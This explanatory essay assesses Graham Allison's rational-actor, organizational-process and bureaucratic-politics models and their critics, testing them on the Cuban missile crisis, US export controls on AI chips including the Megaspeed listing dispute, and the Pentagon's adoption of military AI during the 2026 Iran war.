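# Allison's bureaucratic politics model and government decisions on AI

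## What are Allison's three models, and how well have they stood up to criticism?

The bureaucratic politics model, a theory in political science, explains a government's action as the result of bargaining among officials who want different things and have unequal power. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, developed it in the late 1960s alongside two other models, and applied all three to the American decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962. Scholars of foreign policy have used the models widely since then, and a few writers now apply them to government decisions on artificial intelligence.

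On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy called together about fifteen advisers, known as ExCom, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade to stop further arms shipments. The choice seems odd, because a blockade could not remove the missiles already on the island. Several senior advisers wanted to bomb the sites, while the secretary of defense argued at first that the missiles hardly mattered. Why did the United States choose a blockade?

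Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper the RAND Corporation circulated, argued that how analysts explain a government's decision depends on what they take a government to be. He published a shorter version as a journal article in 1969 and the full study as a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. He based his second model on the work of Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert, who studied how firms and other organizations make decisions. For the third, he drew mainly on Richard Neustadt, who emphasized how much an American president has to persuade. Allison extended this idea to many players bargaining with one another, with the president by far the most powerful.

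Allison explained the difference between the models with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is moving the pieces to win. After several games, the observer might instead suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or the observer might suspect that several people share control of the pieces, want different things, and bargain over every move.

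### The three models

Model I, the rational actor model, reflects how people usually talk about foreign policy. Its unit of analysis is the national choice. The analyst treats the government as a unitary actor with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. To explain what a nation did, the analyst assumes it had a goal that the action served best and infers that goal from the action.

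A Model I account explains the blockade as the best of the available options. A complaint to the United Nations would meet a Soviet veto while the missiles became operational. Fidel Castro did not control the missiles, so a secret approach to him would not remove them. An invasion would send American troops against 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike would kill Russians, might miss some missiles, and would look like Pearl Harbor in reverse. The blockade was firm without being an attack, took place in waters the US Navy dominated, and kept heavier measures in reserve. It also left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether his ships would sail on.

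Model II, organizational process, instead takes the output of an organization as its unit of analysis. It treats a government as a collection of large agencies, each responsible for part of every problem. Agencies coordinate hundreds of people through standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines for handling recurring tasks. Rehearsed clusters of these routines make up an agency's repertoire, and leaders can choose only from that repertoire. Allison's example is Tsar Nicholas II in 1914, who could mobilize the whole Russian army or none of it, because no organization had a routine for mobilizing part. An agency's behaviour changes only slightly from one day to the next, so the best explanation of what it does at time *t* is what it did at *t* − 1.

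A Model II account of the blockade starts before Kennedy knew about the missiles. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of one on 12 September. The report reached headquarters on 21 September, two days after the heads of intelligence had endorsed an estimate that the Soviet Union would not send such weapons. On 4 October the committee in charge of U-2 flights approved one over western Cuba. The CIA and the Air Force then argued about whose pilots should fly it, and the successful flight took place ten days after the approval. If the photographs had been taken earlier or later, the ExCom would have faced a different problem.

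Routine also shaped the options. Kennedy was interested in a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners offered something close to their existing plan for attacking Cuba, with as many as 500 sorties against airfields and depots as well as missile sites. They had classed the missiles as mobile, and their commander would promise no more than 90 percent success for a smaller strike. Civilian experts looked into this in the second week and found that moving a missile took six days, but by then the blockade was in force.

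Model III, called bureaucratic politics (or "governmental politics" in the 1971 book), concerns the people at the top of these organizations. Its unit of analysis is the political outcome. Its players are officials whose positions give them a say in the decision. They bargain along an action channel, the regular procedure for making a given kind of decision, which determines who takes part, when, and with what powers. (Allison's 1968 paper called these channels "circuits".) A player's influence depends on formal authority, expertise, skill in using them, and what the other players believe about all three. To explain an action, the analyst shows who bargained with whom and how the bargaining produced the action, which is often one that nobody intended.

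Allison also adopted the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", commonly called Miles's law after the US budget official Rufus Miles. It means that an official's view on an issue follows from the office they hold.

In the Model III account, domestic politics had limited Kennedy's options before the photographs arrived. Republicans were campaigning on Cuba ahead of the November elections. Kennedy had replied in public that the Soviet weapons there were defensive, and had promised to act if offensive ones appeared. He could therefore hardly do nothing, and he first preferred the air strike. Then a coalition formed against it. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave up his argument that the missiles made little difference and settled on the blockade as a strong response short of bombing. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, did not want his brother to become an American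 Tojo, a reference to Japan's prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, joined them. Kennedy trusted these three more than he trusted the strike's supporters, who included the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the CIA. The coalition and the mistaken Air Force estimate together turned him from the strike to the blockade.

Model III requires a lot of hard-to-get evidence, as Allison acknowledged. Documents rarely record bargaining, each participant knows only part of the story, and memories quickly become distorted. The analyst therefore needs to talk to many participants soon after the decision.

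### What the critics said

The first major attack came within a year of the book, when Krasner (1972) objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that Model III obscures the power of the president, who appoints most of the players and can dismiss them. The president also shapes the action channels, the most important of which is access to the president. Robert Kennedy, for example, took part in the missile crisis because his brother wanted him there, not because his office entitled him to.

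Krasner thought the most important decision was to rule out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy. Allison attributed that decision to the pressures on Kennedy's office. Krasner replied that another president under the same pressures could have chosen differently, and that only Kennedy's values explain why he risked nuclear war over missiles that did not dramatically change the strategic balance. Krasner also attributed only five days of the ten-day delay in finding the missiles to the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force, and the rest to engine failure and bad weather.

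His other objection was moral. If the "machine" makes policy, voters have nobody to punish. Krasner saw this happening with Vietnam, which some writers were describing as a war no president had wanted, and he thought leaders would find the excuse convenient. That is a good reason to be suspicious when officials use the model to describe their own failures, but not to think the model false, since agencies may in fact frustrate presidents even if that is bad for democracy.

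Krasner allowed that agencies make policy by themselves when the president is not paying attention, and he blamed the president for that. The stronger reply to him is that presidents face hundreds of issues and can follow only a few, so this exception covers a good deal of what governments do. Wilfrid Kohl compared several models of foreign policy making in 1975 and similarly found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly where the president and close aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. Krasner also conceded that Allison was more convincing on how officials carried out the blockade than on how Kennedy chose it.

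Krasner thought the ExCom showed that officials' posts do not predict their opinions. The generals did urge force, but their civilian chief, McNamara, was among the most cautious members. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who held no office at the time, argued for the air strike. In 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense pressed for diplomacy on Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military. Robert Art (1973) and David Welch (1992) also examined whether office predicts opinion. According to Bendor and Hammond's *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Art argued that senior officials often share a mindset. Advisers to Kennedy and other presidents agreed unanimously, or nearly so, on the need for force in Korea, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Vietnam. If they agreed that much, they had less to bargain over than Model III implies.

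Allison claimed only that a player's office reliably predicts his position on "large classes of issues", and the examples he gave were budgets and procurement. He illustrated this with the fight over the B-36 bomber, in which an admiral called the plane a bad gamble and the secretary of the Air Force praised it, as their offices would predict. To account for other issues, he added that players bring "baggage" to the job, meaning their convictions, loyalties and debts. This lets the model explain McNamara, but it also makes the model impossible to refute, because an analyst can appeal to office when it fits and to baggage when it does not. Miles's law is best kept for disputes over money, missions and jurisdiction.

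Bendor and Hammond examined the logic of the models rather than the history. They sorted models of policymaking into twelve types, according to whether there is one decision-maker, several with the same goals or several with conflicting goals, whether the decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Models II and III, which Allison presented as alternatives, can both fall into the same type, in which several decision-makers of limited rationality have conflicting goals and incomplete information.

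They found Model I too simple to be a fair rival to the other two models. Its actor has in practice one goal, decides once, and faces no uncertainty. It also ignores how an opponent will respond, which is the central problem of international politics. Game theory deals with this problem, and it undermines the habit of inferring a nation's goal from its action. In one of their examples, the United States chooses between intensive and casual inspection of Cuba while the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. Intensive inspection is worth 1 to the Americans if there are missiles and −1 if there are none; casual inspection is worth −1 and 2. The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if inspection is casual. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side always wants to switch, so each side has to choose unpredictably. If the Soviet Union installs missiles with probability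 *p*, intensive inspection is worth 2*p* − 1 to the Americans on average and casual inspection is worth 2 − 3*p*. The Americans are willing to vary their choice only when these are equal, at *p* = 3/5. Because the same Soviet goals can lead to either action, observing whether missiles were installed would reveal little about those goals.

Their case against Model II is the most damaging, because it concerns what readers usually take away from the book. Allison inferred that simple routines produce simple, predictable behaviour, which does not follow. Chess, which he used as a metaphor, has only six kinds of piece and a few rules, yet nobody could play through all the possible games. Even a single fixed rule can produce irregular behaviour. For example, if we start from 0.4 and repeatedly apply *x*ₜ₊₁ = 3.7*x*ₜ(1 − *x*ₜ), the values run 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, and never settle down.

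Routines can also help organizations. Simon, from whom Allison took much of the model, had stressed that routines let people of limited ability do things together that none could do alone. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on the same key component. If each of *n* independent teams succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For four teams with a 50 percent chance each, that is about 94 percent. Bendor and Hammond asked how the United States could have found the Soviet missiles in Cuba or run a blockade without routines.

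They judged Model III too complicated to test. It allows for personality, friendship, reputation, deadlines and confusion, but includes almost nothing about hierarchy. That is an odd gap, since most of the officials it describes report to one another. The model leaves unclear why a president would bargain with people the president can fire. Subordinates may have allies in Congress or know things the president does not, but these advantages vary from case to case, and Allison did not work out when they matter.

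They also argued that the blockade did not result from bargaining, since Allison offered no evidence that Kennedy preferred anything else. This goes too far, because by Allison's account Kennedy first wanted the air strike, and his advisers and a wrong estimate turned him away from it. But persuading a president is different from outbargaining him, so Model III still explains the central decision of the crisis rather poorly.

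The best defence of the models is that Allison claimed less for them than his critics assumed. He called them "conceptual", said he had no satisfactory theory, and described the propositions of Model II as tendencies that hold more or less. Even Bendor and Hammond credited him with showing a generation of scholars how to compare rival explanations. Used in this way, the models help an investigator decide what to look for, but they are not evidence that it is there.

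Allison and Zelikow's revised edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999) added material from American and Soviet archives, including recordings of Kennedy's meetings, and renamed Model II "organizational behavior". It kept the central premise that different lenses yield different pictures of the same event. The revision did not settle the argument. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein acknowledged the book's influence but found the revision unsatisfactory.

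### The missiles in Turkey

One story from the crisis looks like perfect evidence for Allison. The United States had nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, and they were the obvious thing to trade for the missiles in Cuba. Allison wrote in 1968 that Kennedy had ordered them withdrawn before the crisis. In the version that spread, officials had ignored the order, and Kennedy discovered during the crisis that the missiles were still there.

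Historians who later went through the files found no such order. They found an August 1962 memorandum in which the White House asked the Defense Department what could be done to get the Jupiters out of Turkey. Officials had been given a question to study, so they were not defying Kennedy. He eventually gave up the missiles through a private assurance that his brother gave the Soviet ambassador, and they left Turkey some months after the crisis. The story of the earlier order may have lasted partly because it made that trade look like no concession.

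Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how insiders friendly to Kennedy dominated the first accounts, which told of an American victory through brilliant management. Later researchers saw a dangerous draw that owed a good deal to last-minute compromise and luck. A leader's friends have a reason to emphasize defied orders, since these move the blame down the hierarchy. Krasner's worry about responsibility therefore also applies to the evidence.

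The same caution applies to Allison's other example of a defied order. Kennedy reportedly told the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from the place and time of one boarding that the ships had stayed where they were, and he admitted that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative. The distances also differ between accounts. In his 1968 paper, Allison put the Navy's original line 500 miles out. In Krasner's retelling of Allison's book, Kennedy ordered the line moved in from 800 miles to 500, so a destroyer at 500 miles would have been where he wanted it. Researchers need to find the order and check what it said before they explain why an agency disobeyed it.

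### When bureaucratic politics matters

Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department policy planner then at Georgetown University, took up the charge of vagueness in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019). He names Allison, accepts Bendor and Hammond's point that the theory was under-specified, and applies it to AI himself. His remedy is to stop asking whether bureaucratic politics matters and to ask when. He gives four conditions:

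- It matters less in a crisis, when agencies tend to defer to the president, and more in calmer periods.
- It matters more while officials are formulating a policy or carrying it out than when leaders are setting the agenda or choosing among options.
- It matters more where career staff make the decisions than where political appointees do.
- It matters less where the use of force is at issue, and more where agencies compete for scarce resources.

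Imbrie asserts these conditions without testing them, but they fit the Cuban case well. Kennedy personally chose the blockade, and the decision was about the use of force in a crisis. Model III is least likely to explain decisions of this kind, and the critics' objections to it were strongest here. The Air Force's plans and the Navy's conduct at sea belong to the formulation and execution of policy, and even Krasner made concessions about those stages.

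In 2019 Imbrie thought AI policy met the conditions for strong bureaucratic influence. There was no immediate crisis. Leaders had already declared AI a priority and some 20 countries had published strategies, so the work had passed to the people who draft and implement policy. Few leaders understood the technology, so much was left to career experts, and the hardest question was how to divide limited money. He expected similar friction within the Chinese state. American controls on AI chip exports have since provided a test of his view.

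Krasner, himself a critic of Allison, qualifies the first condition. In a crisis, a president may have to accept whatever options the agencies have ready because there is no time to improve them, as happened with the air strike. In an AI emergency, agencies might likewise defer to the president, who could still choose only among plans they had already written.

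## Do the models explain US export controls on AI chips?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of chips used to train and run advanced AI systems. These controls are a fairly good test of Allison's models because several departments help decide them, written rules set out what each department may do, and some of the disputes have become public. Reporters who covered these disputes did not use Allison's models, so applying the models to these events is an interpretation.

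### Who has a say

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, drafts and enforces the controls. Other departments and the White House comment on each rule before BIS publishes it.

Companies apply to BIS for export licences. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days to respond, and silence counts as consent. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce appointee, decides alone. A department that loses has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority. The next appeal is to a board of cabinet secretaries chaired by the secretary of commerce, and the last is to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days.

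The End-User Review Committee, a different body, controls the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Commerce chairs the committee. Any member can propose a name, and a majority can add it, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Here too, members who lose a vote can appeal as far as the president.

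Commerce cannot formally block a listing that most of the committee wants, but it can delay one at two points. The committee's 30 days to vote on a proposal begin only when the chair circulates it. After the vote, the listing has no legal effect until BIS writes and publishes the rule. The other departments can take the matter to the president, but they then have to keep the president's attention until the rule is published.

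### The October 2022 controls

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Much of the design came from staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates agencies on security policy. Two of them, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, had worked on the idea at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2020, Khan and Carrick Flynn had argued that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chip-making equipment so that China would keep depending on these countries for advanced chips.

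Model I explains the decision well. On 16 September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The analyst therefore does not have to infer the goal from the action, a habit Bendor and Hammond objected to. A government with Sullivan's goal would restrict the chips, the machines that make them and the help of American engineers all at once, as the rule did.

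Model I is less helpful on the details, because a careful unitary actor would have expected Nvidia to modify its chips to avoid the restrictions. BIS gave each chip a score, calculated by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. It restricted a chip only if the score reached 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the data exchange rate to 400, left the processing speed unchanged, and within weeks was offering the result to Chinese customers as the A800.

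Part of the rule drew on BIS's existing repertoire, as Model II would predict. To cover chips made abroad, BIS extended a legal device it had already used against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and Russia in early 2022.

Model III explains less here, since the NSC staff, the national security adviser and the president wanted roughly the same thing. The think tank also matters more than the model implies. Chhabra and Khan formed their views before they held office, so their posts explain their influence but not their opinions. Krasner would add that the president could have hired other people if he had wanted different advice.

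### The 2023 dispute over the threshold

BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023, eleven months after the A800 appeared. The new rule dropped the limit on data exchange and restricted any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, along with some less powerful ones. The A800 had the same score as the A100, so it could no longer go to China without a licence.

Commerce proposed a threshold that would have let Nvidia keep selling a chip close to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House opposed this and won. The two rules don't show this dispute, and on their own they suggest a government correcting a mistake. Model III fits the episode better than it fits 2022, because the players disagreed and the final threshold was not the one that Commerce, the department in charge, had wanted. Miles's law also fits, since Commerce promotes American exports as well as controlling them, and it took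 the more commercial position.

This does not show that bargaining determined the threshold. The other agencies and the White House were on the same side, so a president who overruled Commerce would have produced the same threshold. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which most agencies want one thing and the president is undecided. The Megaspeed dispute of 2026 is closer to such a case.

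### Backlogs and lost staff

Licensing delays are the most direct evidence for Model II. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, in what one official called the longest backlog in more than 30 years. Experienced officials had left, and the delays held up sales to many countries, including sales that the government wanted to encourage. A long enough delay has the same effect as a ban for a company that cannot ship without a licence, even though no leader decided to impose one.

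The backlog is organizational output in Allison's sense, but it does not fit his rule that an agency will do tomorrow roughly what it did yesterday, because BIS used to process applications much faster. The people Reuters interviewed blamed turmoil at the agency and the management of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs it, and these are failures of leadership more than of routine. The backlog supports Bendor and Hammond's point that organizations need routines, and people who know them, to get anything done, but it does not show that routines determine what the government decides about China.

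### Nvidia and the president

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 rule. Its performance score was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which further restrictions began. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need licences for the H20 anyway. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the administration said it would grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had negotiated a lower share.

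In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, whose score of about 15,800 is more than three times the limit that had stopped the A800. The government would take 25 percent, which two senior Democrats in Congress called "an unconstitutional export tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*).

Krasner's argument about presidential power explains these decisions better than any of Allison's models. Between 2023 and 2025 the agencies kept their missions and their places on the committees, but a new president with different views took office. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 11 November, that Huang largely persuaded both Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to sell China less powerful chips. Huang argued that sales would keep China dependent on the United States and discourage it from developing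 its own chips. This could be a rational strategy, and Khan and Flynn also wanted China to stay dependent. But their 2020 proposal was about restricting chip-making equipment, so the shared goal does not settle which chips to sell.

Huang held no government post. Allison allowed for "ad hoc players", including legislators, journalists and spokesmen for interest groups, but gave them a peripheral role. Huang could make his case directly to the president, without needing an agency to take it up. Trump also had a stake in Nvidia worth more than $60 million, according to the Washington Post, as cited in Talking Points Memo's *Trump Is Not Going to Pin Nvidia Blame on Lutnick — For Now*. The stake alone does not show that it influenced him, but an account that considers only official positions would miss it.

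### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. It has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a Reuters figure that Mollman cites. US investigators suspected it of passing chips on to China, which Megaspeed denies.

The early stages largely followed standard enforcement procedure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its regular monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

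The reason for that handover is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce stopped its own investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators and said that a senior Commerce official had agreed to this. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), Commerce officials replied that the senior official had not interfered in the case or told anyone to share information with Nvidia. The newspaper's report implies that a company influenced an agency's routine from outside, while on Commerce's account the handover was part of that routine.

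Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in their other *Scoop* article that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers to act since autumn 2025. Caputo and Curi say that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, but that Lutnick delayed it each time.

The account of the November decision begins in the White House Situation Room, where the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list. The secretaries of defense and state and the US trade representative sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree, but added quietly that he needed to check with the president. The others had heard him agree before without anything happening, and they believed he had used private meetings with Trump to change the president's mind. So they all went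 to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned of a trade war. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and then told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop options and come back.

The bureaucratic politics model partly explains US export controls on AI chips. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decides by majority vote which companies to add to the Entity List, so a listing can result from bargaining among agencies. The model fits the controls on Nvidia's H20 chip less well. In April 2025 the government required Nvidia to get a license to sell the H20 to China. In July, after Jensen Huang met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. This reversal suggests that the president's own view can matter more than bargaining among agencies.

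The trade representative has no seat on the committee. If the Treasury was taking part, then it, State and Defense had three of the five votes, a majority. Without the Treasury, State and Defense had two of four and would have needed Energy. So the departments pressing for a listing may well have had the votes, but the published accounts describe meetings of deputies and cabinet members and mention no committee vote before November. If the accounts are right, Lutnick's advantage was that nothing could happen until his department circulated a proposal and wrote a rule. Republican senator Pete Ricketts seems to have seen the problem the same way. His bill would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed and imposed restrictions in the meantime.

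On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on Chinese companies that use restricted chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. The rule imposes licensing on advanced chips for data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The press release is hard to explain with Model I, because a government with a single will would have no reason to announce which of its departments had written a rule, or to suggest that the department issuing it had not.

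Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, 18 days after the Oval Office meeting. BIS will refuse licences to supply them by default. On the same day, Nvidia's board brought Huang back after Trump assured it that Huang's return would not endanger national security.

Even then, the wording of the listing caused an argument. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the listing left out a footnote that BIS often uses to cover foreign-made goods containing American technology. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official, doubted that the government could stop sales of AI chips to Megaspeed without it. BIS replied that its other rules already covered all such chips. If BIS is right, the omission has no effect, but the exchange shows how much can depend on which department drafts the text.

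### Did Lutnick defy the president?

The claim that Trump approved action three times comes from unnamed officials. Caputo and Curi spoke to six people, some who had heard the discussions and some who had only been told about them. Everyone else in the Situation Room had opposed Lutnick, so a participant who talked to reporters was likely to be one of his opponents. The sources also spoke during a spy scandal, when it was useful to show that someone else had caused the delay. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. Commerce had its own interest in the story, and its joint statement with Justice credited the investigation to "excellent work" under Lutnick.

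Some of the story does not depend on the leaks. Bessent said publicly that other departments had wanted the listing. *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ricketts named three of them. BIS itself attributed the data centre rule to the Treasury and the NSC. These statements establish that the departments disagreed and that Commerce was slow, but not that Lutnick disobeyed an order. The story of Kennedy's order on the Turkish missiles is a reason for caution, because it was discredited when historians looked for the order. Trump may have given a firm instruction in May, or agreed in general terms and left the timing open.

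Trump's explanation supports the milder reading. Asked about Megaspeed before he left for Asia to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, he said that if the government acted, "you could have a blow-up with China". He added that relations were very good and that he understood both sides, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* (2026) reports that he also ruled out firing Lutnick. If Trump wanted a trade deal more than the controls, he had little reason to punish the delay. He might even have found it convenient, since he could agree with his security advisers while his commerce secretary avoided a dispute with Beijing. The listing was also less urgent than its supporters implied, because Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

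This version can also account for the timing. Before November, a listing risked a quarrel with China and few voters had heard of Megaspeed. After the scandal, doing nothing became politically damaging at home, so a single rational actor would have changed course at about the same time.

The offices of the people involved explain only some of their positions. Lutnick acted as a commerce secretary might, and so did Commerce in 2023, under a different party and secretary. The Defense Department's support for restriction is also unsurprising. But the Treasury looks after financial markets and the wider economy, and Bessent had led the trade talks with China, so Miles's law would wrongly predict that he sided with Lutnick. The trade representative, whose job is to negotiate trade agreements, fits the law almost as poorly. An analyst could explain Bessent's position by his convictions or by a rivalry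 with Lutnick, but neither explanation relies on Miles's law.

The most plausible explanation is that Trump was indifferent and Commerce controlled the drafting. Trump seems to have been willing to approve the restrictions when several advisers pressed him, but not to insist on them afterwards. That left the matter to Commerce, as Krasner and Imbrie would both expect when a president is not paying close attention. In 2023, the White House had stayed on the side of the other agencies, and Commerce lost. Two cases are too few to prove the pattern, but they suggest that a department that controls the drafting can delay a decision but has little power to refuse it.

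Several developments could still change this account. The criminal investigation continues, with no reported charges against Megaspeed. Both parties in Congress support bills to tighten the controls and may attach them to the annual defence bill. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced on 3 December that Lutnick would testify voluntarily before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The senators could usefully ask him exactly what Trump approved in May and August, and whether there is a written record of it.

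## Do they explain how the US adopts military AI and reacts to an AI emergency?

Model II should explain decisions best at the Pentagon, which employs millions of people and spends nearly $1 trillion a year, mostly through fixed procedures. Applying Allison's models here is an interpretation, as it was with the chip controls.

### How the Pentagon adopts AI

An AI system has to get through budgeting, purchasing, testing and security approval before the armed forces can use it widely. A service plans its budget about two years before it spends the money, and AI companies replace their systems faster than that. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that the later steps are no quicker. Few purchasing officers can write a contract that charges by use instead of a fixed price. Testers are used to systems that do one task and stay the same. Security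 officials can take 12 to 18 months to certify that a system is safe for a government network, and by then the company may have replaced the version they reviewed. In a mid-2026 survey, no Pentagon decision-maker reported a wait of under six months.

These procedures favour suppliers that have already completed them. They also favour tools that fit into an existing job, because an office will want such a tool and push it through the procedures.

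The standard example of a tool that did not fit is the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone. In 2013 it landed on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, and in 2015 it refuelled in flight. The Navy never developed it into a combat aircraft, and the follow-on programme produced the MQ-25, an unarmed tanker that refuels crewed fighters. One explanation, from Model II, is that pilots run naval aviation, and a strike drone might replace them while a tanker helps them. But Model I can explain the tanker about as well, because fighters were spending many of their flights refuelling one another, so carriers needed tankers, and civilian leaders in the Pentagon backed the change.

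Project Maven had an easier start inside the military. Analysts had far more drone video than they could watch, and the project began in 2017 as software to help them search it. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the contractor Palantir.

In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that an office's rank also matters. The Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2021 as an equal of the research office, then moved it inside that office in August 2025. They predicted that AI projects would now get stuck in the normal budget process. Plumb used to run the demoted office, so her view fits Miles's law, though that does not make it wrong.

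### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Pentagon leaders removed many barriers to adopting AI in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the main operational testing office roughly in half. A January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. The strategy also required the department to adopt new AI systems within 30 days of their release. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

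The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days. This appears to refute the prediction that demoting the office would slow everything down.

These numbers overstate the breadth of the change. The department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. It also missed the deadlines for setting up a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee, all of which Congress had authorized. A leader can waive a rule with a signature, but testing a system takes engineers and computers that the department doesn't have. In 2024 an Army corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and Kane and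 Chaudhry know of no newer public figure.

I think this evidence reflects several causes. Leaders sped up the entry of new suppliers, and the war explains the scale of use, but commanders went to war with a nine-year-old programme because that was what they had. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its systems for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, yet commanders were still using its tool soon afterwards. This need not have been disobedience, because replacing software in the middle of a campaign is hard, and Model II would lead us to expect it.

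Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer a rival explanation that does not depend on bargaining among officials. Governments rely on private experts for military AI, and tighter control makes those experts less useful. Governments have reason to leave companies free when technology changes fast, and to control them when rivalry with other powers is intense. Where both pressures are strong, the theory predicts strict, binding rules. This prediction fits the dispute with Anthropic and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that told the department to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology. However, the theory does not explain why Claude stayed in use after the blacklisting.

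### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Bloomberg later reported on an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarizes its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the administration. The headline mentions only AI, but the summary lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. Kane and Chaudhry, writing a month earlier, thought the evidence pointed to old intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct error by an AI system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

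An old record that passes from one agency's database into another's target list would be a typical Model II failure, like the CIA report on Cuba that reached headquarters two days too late. But leaders chose the staffing cuts that reportedly gutted the office for protecting civilians, and blaming "the system" would hide that choice.

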